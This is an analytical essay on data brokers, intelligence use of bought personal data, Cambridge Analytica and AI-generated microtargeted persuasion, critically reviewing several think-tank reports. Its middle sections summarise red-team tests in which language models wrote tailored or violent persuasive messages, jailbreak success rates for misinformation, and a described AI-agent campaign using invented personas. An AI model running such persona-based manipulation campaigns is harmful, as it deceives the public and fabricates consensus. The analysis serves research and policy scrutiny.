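The Centre's fifth recommendation, that armed forces use data to improve their situational awareness and gain a tactical edge, fits poorly with the others. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats do not say whether this includes personal data from brokers. Elsewhere in the report, they criticise American agencies, including the Secret Service, for buying location data that would otherwise require a warrant.

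Allied governments buy such data. According to Interface, at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. Dutch services have acquired several data sets with tens of millions of entries. The trade in personal data exposed Norwegian soldiers, and Norway's own intelligence service has bought metadata from companies, a practice that the country's oversight committee judged unlawful under current rules.

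Interface asked the people who supervise intelligence agencies how well they can control the agencies' purchases of commercial data. Ten delegations answered in writing, and twelve oversight bodies from eleven democracies attended a workshop in May 2025. An independent body outside the executive helps to authorise purchases in advance in only two countries. All delegations but one said that agencies do not have to tell them about a new contract. None had inspected or audited the transfer of commercial data to other agencies or foreign partners. According to the study's summary, none of them can block a contract, but according to a later chapter, "almost all" cannot. The answers are anonymous, so readers cannot match them to countries, and they do not show how much the agencies buy.

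Buying data also carries risks for the armed forces. Interface warns that a company can infer an agency's interests from its analysts' searches and might pass that information to an adversary. A buyer that cannot trace data to its source may act on records that are wrong or have been tampered with.

There is still a good case for some purchases. An army can hardly know what a file like NRK's reveals about its bases unless it obtains one, and the Centre's advice on red teams suggests doing so. The army could limit the purchase to data about its own sites and delete it afterwards. Regular buying for intelligence is harder to defend, because it gives a government a reason to keep the market open. Interface does not propose a ban but wants warrants, checks before an agency signs a contract, and a register of the databases that agencies use. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats recommend both regulating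 brokers and exploiting data, but do not say which should take priority when a law that protects soldiers would also deny data to their own country's intelligence service.

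## From audience data to persuasion written by AI

Microtargeting means using personal data to pick out narrow groups or individuals and send them different messages. The Centre was warning about it before language models were good enough to write the messages. In 2019 Bay and Biteniece described how an advertiser could combine a trait Facebook had inferred about users, such as an interest in changing mobile carriers, with an employer they had listed, such as a country's armed forces. Their best-known example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns.

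### Cambridge Analytica and the data it bought

Bay and Biteniece wrote that Cambridge Analytica had "allegedly" analysed thousands of data points on hundreds of millions of Americans. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats wrote less cautiously that the company built psychological profiles from improperly obtained social media data on more than 87 million people, and that Donald Trump's presidential campaign and the Brexit Leave campaign used its services to sway voters.

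Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been investigating Cambridge Analytica since 2017, and its findings contradict part of this account. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) explained that 87 million was Facebook's upper estimate of how many people worldwide had their data collected by a personality quiz app. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million of them. These were American voters, so the data could not have played a part in the British referendum. The company did a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing a political party's membership data. Another group, Vote Leave, used the Canadian company AggregateIQ, which had close ties to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, and this may explain the confusion. Parliament published the letter on 6 October 2020. The data broker report cites web pages read as late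 as 12 October, so there was still time to correct it.

The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica was a large customer of data brokers, a finding Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats do not mention. In September 2015 its data from the brokers Acxiom and Infogroup covered 160 million people, with about 500 data points on each, while its psychological data covered 30 million people, with ten data points on each. Staff matched the Facebook data to the commercial files by name, date of birth and location. They then used ordinary, freely available software to predict each voter's personality and party loyalty, and grouped similar voters as possible audiences for advertising.

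These predictions were probably poor. The ICO judged that they were likely to be much less accurate for people who were not in the training data, and it found internal messages in which staff doubted the company's public claims. It could not determine which Facebook data, if any, went into a particular campaign. It investigated how the company handled data and did not examine whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. Cambridge Analytica is therefore good evidence that a buyer can merge broker data with other records to choose an audience, but weak evidence that the resulting messages work.

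### The simulated campaign of 2024

A few years later, a language model could do much of this analysis and write the messages too. In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) simulated a campaign about the farmers' protests then under way in Europe. Acting as a red team, they tried to design messages that would win over people who opposed the protests.

The researchers started with social media posts in German and Russian. They removed accounts that seemed to belong to groups or coordinated campaigns, and used a language model to find users who did not support the protests. This left 570 accounts on X, 594 on Facebook and 510 on the Russian network VKontakte, with about 679,000 posts between them. Another model turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then used these numbers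 to group the posts by topic. It found 90 topics on Facebook, 115 on X and 163 on VKontakte, which the researchers merged by hand into broader themes. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the users by attitude and described what might change their minds.

For that description, GPT-4o used a scheme called COM-B. According to this scheme, a behaviour (B) depends on a person's capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M), so anyone who wants to change the behaviour should find out which of the three stands in the way. GPT-4o's analysis of the Facebook users included the following:

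| Factor | GPT-4o's description of the users | Change it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | They understand environmental policy well | Teach them about the economic pressures on small farms |
| Opportunity | They hear that extremists have taken over the protests, and rarely meet farmers | Spread positive stories about farmers and arrange farm visits |
| Motivation | They want to protect the environment and democracy, and dislike disruption | Stress the goals they share with farmers |

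The researchers then asked five models for messages tailored to each group, in either a reasonable or a confrontational tone. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Grok-1 wrote them, but Claude 3 Sonnet refused to write persuasive messages on a controversial subject. In its message for the Facebook users, Gemini praised their commitment to sustainability, then argued that most farmers only wanted fair prices. It also played down the role of extremists, although the researchers had not told it how many took part. GPT-4o and Gemini stopped complying when the researchers asked for offensive and violent messages. Llama and Grok, which anyone can download, never refused. Haiduchyk and colleagues recommended stronger safeguards for both commercial and open models. The developers have since replaced all five models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

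The tailoring was cruder than the long procedure suggests. GPT-4o also rated each group's agreeableness, a personality trait, on a scale from -1 to 1, and all three groups scored -0.5. The researchers used the score largely as a measure of how strongly one group opposed another. Because they had chosen all three groups for not supporting the protests, they learned little from it. They also describe the Facebook users inconsistently. In the COM-B analysis, these users understand environmental policy well, but the researchers later attribute their opposition to "insufficient awareness about environmental issues".

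Haiduchyk and colleagues call such messages "powerful", but they did not test any of them on people. At least one, GPT-4o's confrontational message for X users, might well have failed. It attacked the government but also accused farmers of plunging people's lives into "total chaos". The X users already believed something similar, so the message was more likely to confirm their opposition to the protests than to change it.

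The data came from social media posts, not from brokers, so any link between bought data and AI persuasion is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because brokers might have information that posts lack. The researchers noted, for example, that they could not reliably infer users' education from posts alone. A broker might supply a person's education, employer or debts, though with many errors, and could cover people who never post. An email address or advertising identifier would also give an adversary a way to reach people. But to combine a broker's record with someone's posts, the adversary would have to match it to the right social media account, which is difficult if the account does not use a real name.

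### Did the 2026 campaign take place?

In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) argue that anyone can now build a system of AI agents that finds a vulnerable community, invents personas, writes and posts messages, and learns from the response. The Centre published the report in April 2026, and the AI security company Enkrypt AI contributed to it.

As part of their evidence, the researchers tried to make each of eight language models break its rules, and counted the share of attempts that succeeded. For misinformation, the rate was 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 17% for GPT-5, 71.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1. It reached 80% for an open model with its safety training removed. The report does not give the number of attempts, but all eight rates are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 attempts per model. If that is right, the three-point gap between Gemini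 and DeepSeek could easily be due to chance.

Gemini, an American model, scored almost as badly as DeepSeek, although Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia conclude that Western models resist misuse better than others. Gemini was also less than nine points below the model without safety training. For other harmful content, such as help with planning crimes, the gap was far wider, at 3.5% against 74.5%. Removing safeguards therefore made a much bigger difference to dangerous instructions than to misinformation, which some ordinary commercial models already wrote most of the time. The test did not measure whether anyone would believe the false texts.

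The report describes a seven-day campaign of false claims about heart medication. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, the system chose a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety, created five personas and spread its story to other platforms. By the seventh day, the campaign had reached more than 85,000 users, 347 real people were repeating its claims, and searches for "natural heart supplements" had risen by 35% in the target groups.

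It is unclear whether this happened. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia write that the system "executed" the campaign and that it "achieved measurable behavioural change", which suggests real posts and real readers. But they call the account a "walkthrough" and give no dates, method or source for the figures. They do not say how they measured searches among such a small audience, or whether anyone told the readers afterwards that the claims were false. A live experiment would have exposed anxious people to false information about their heart medicine, and it would be strange for a research body to run one without discussing the ethics.

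Enkrypt AI's account does not settle whether the campaign was a live operation or a scenario. Enkrypt AI's *The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense* states that more than 350 "real users" echoed the campaign, slightly more than the Centre's 347. But it also describes the work as turning a "theoretical risk" into an operational framework, and quotes Chia calling the threat "theoretical". The Centre reports that the system learned 47 new tactics for future campaigns, while Enkrypt AI presents 47 as the number of tactics the study mapped. The campaign was more likely a scenario, and the figures are not reliable evidence of what AI can do until the Centre explains how it got them. Even if they are accurate, only about 0.4% of the people reached (347 of 85,000) repeated the claims.

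### The case for Western use

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia end by arguing that Western forces should use these techniques too. They want "controlled development programmes" for systems that could adopt personas and produce content for audiences in adversary countries, including models without the usual safety limits. They reason that a purely defensive posture would leave the initiative to adversaries who do not hold back.

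The proposal has some merit, because a state that only removes false posts will always be reacting. But it conflicts with the report's own account of the threat. The report says the main harm is fabricated social consensus, more than any particular falsehood, and a Western network of invented personas would fabricate consensus in the same way. Readers at home could also see the posts, since online discussions cross borders. If an adversary exposed the network, it could use the discovery to dismiss genuine critics as Western inventions.

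The proposal also mentions "appropriate governance frameworks" without saying who would approve an operation, whether its messages would have to be true, or which audiences would be off limits. The EU's AI Act would not fill this gap. Haiduchyk and colleagues explain that it bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but exempts systems designed exclusively for military use. Bergmanis-Korāts was an author of both reports, but the 2026 proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2024 call for stronger safeguards on open models. A more defensible programme would use AI to translate and adapt truthful messages that a government publishes under its own name. This would provide some of the speed that Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia want without using invented people.

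### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The Centre's two AI reports assume that a message tailored to its audience persuades better than a general one. Trials that compare tailored and untailored messages from the same AI model have had mixed results.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such advantage when a model tailored political messages to people's demographic details. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against generalising from their own finding, because they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. They expected more capable models to do better. Both results can be right,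 since a psychological profile may be more useful to a persuader than age or education.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied conversations instead of single messages. They assigned 900 people to short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent, taking debates between two people without personal data as the baseline:

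| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | -16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | -15.7% | -42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. An 81.2% increase in the odds means that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive (1.812 ÷ 2.812). This is a large effect, but it does not show how much the personal data contributed, because the baseline opponent was a human.

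Comparing GPT-4 with the personal data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.487, an advantage of 48.7% for GPT-4 with the data. Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04, but in September 2026 they published a correction of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from -2.9% to +127.6% (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They now say that this comparison cannot establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

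The data may still have helped, since the best estimate is a sizeable gain and, with only 150 debates for each type of opponent, the study could easily have missed a real one. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) uses the 81.2% increase as evidence that an AI system can tailor its influence to the individual, but that figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 had over humans without the data. The same article cites other experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between political candidates by more than video advertising typically does. It does not report how much of that shift depended on personal data.

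An adversary using bought data would face harder conditions than those in the experiment. The participants had supplied their own details, which were probably far more accurate than a broker's. They were also arguing a side that researchers had assigned them, so some may have had little attachment to it. GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, even when it had personal data. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, which does not fit the claim in *Beyond Spam Bots* that AI content is now "indistinguishable from human". However, GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to spot.

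### Choosing whom to approach

Personal data may be more valuable for choosing a target than for wording a message. A blackmailer needs one true and damaging fact, and an impostor needs to know whom the target trusts. Trials of political persuasion do not measure the use of data for blackmail or impersonation. Bay and Biteniece drew a similar distinction in 2019, calling the malicious use of data "a more serious problem than targeted messaging". Their examples included impersonation and doxing, the release of selected information about someone to damage or pressure them.

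American researchers have considered similar threats. In a project sponsored by the US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute, Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab (2023) brought together experts to imagine how someone might use microtargeting to attack important individuals or the people close to them. *Data as Ammunition*, published by the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also considers lower-ranking soldiers and their families, warning of attacks on their finances, social lives and mental health. It suggests that an automated attack could take milliseconds and cost virtually nothing. That may be true of sending a message, but it leaves out the work of collecting and checking the data.

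Checking the data matters more for blackmail than for persuasion. A persuasion campaign loses little if some of its messages reach the wrong people, but a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a debt that does not exist will fail, and may prompt the target to report the attempt. An adversary would therefore want to check a broker's records before approaching anyone, and a language model could make this much cheaper.

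The 2024 simulation gives an idea of how much labour AI could save. Reading the 679,000 posts at ten seconds each would take one person almost 1,900 hours, or about 47 weeks at 40 hours a week. Software sorted the posts by topic, and language models then helped to pick out users by attitude. Haiduchyk and colleagues inspected the results but give no error rate, so it is unclear how accurate they were.
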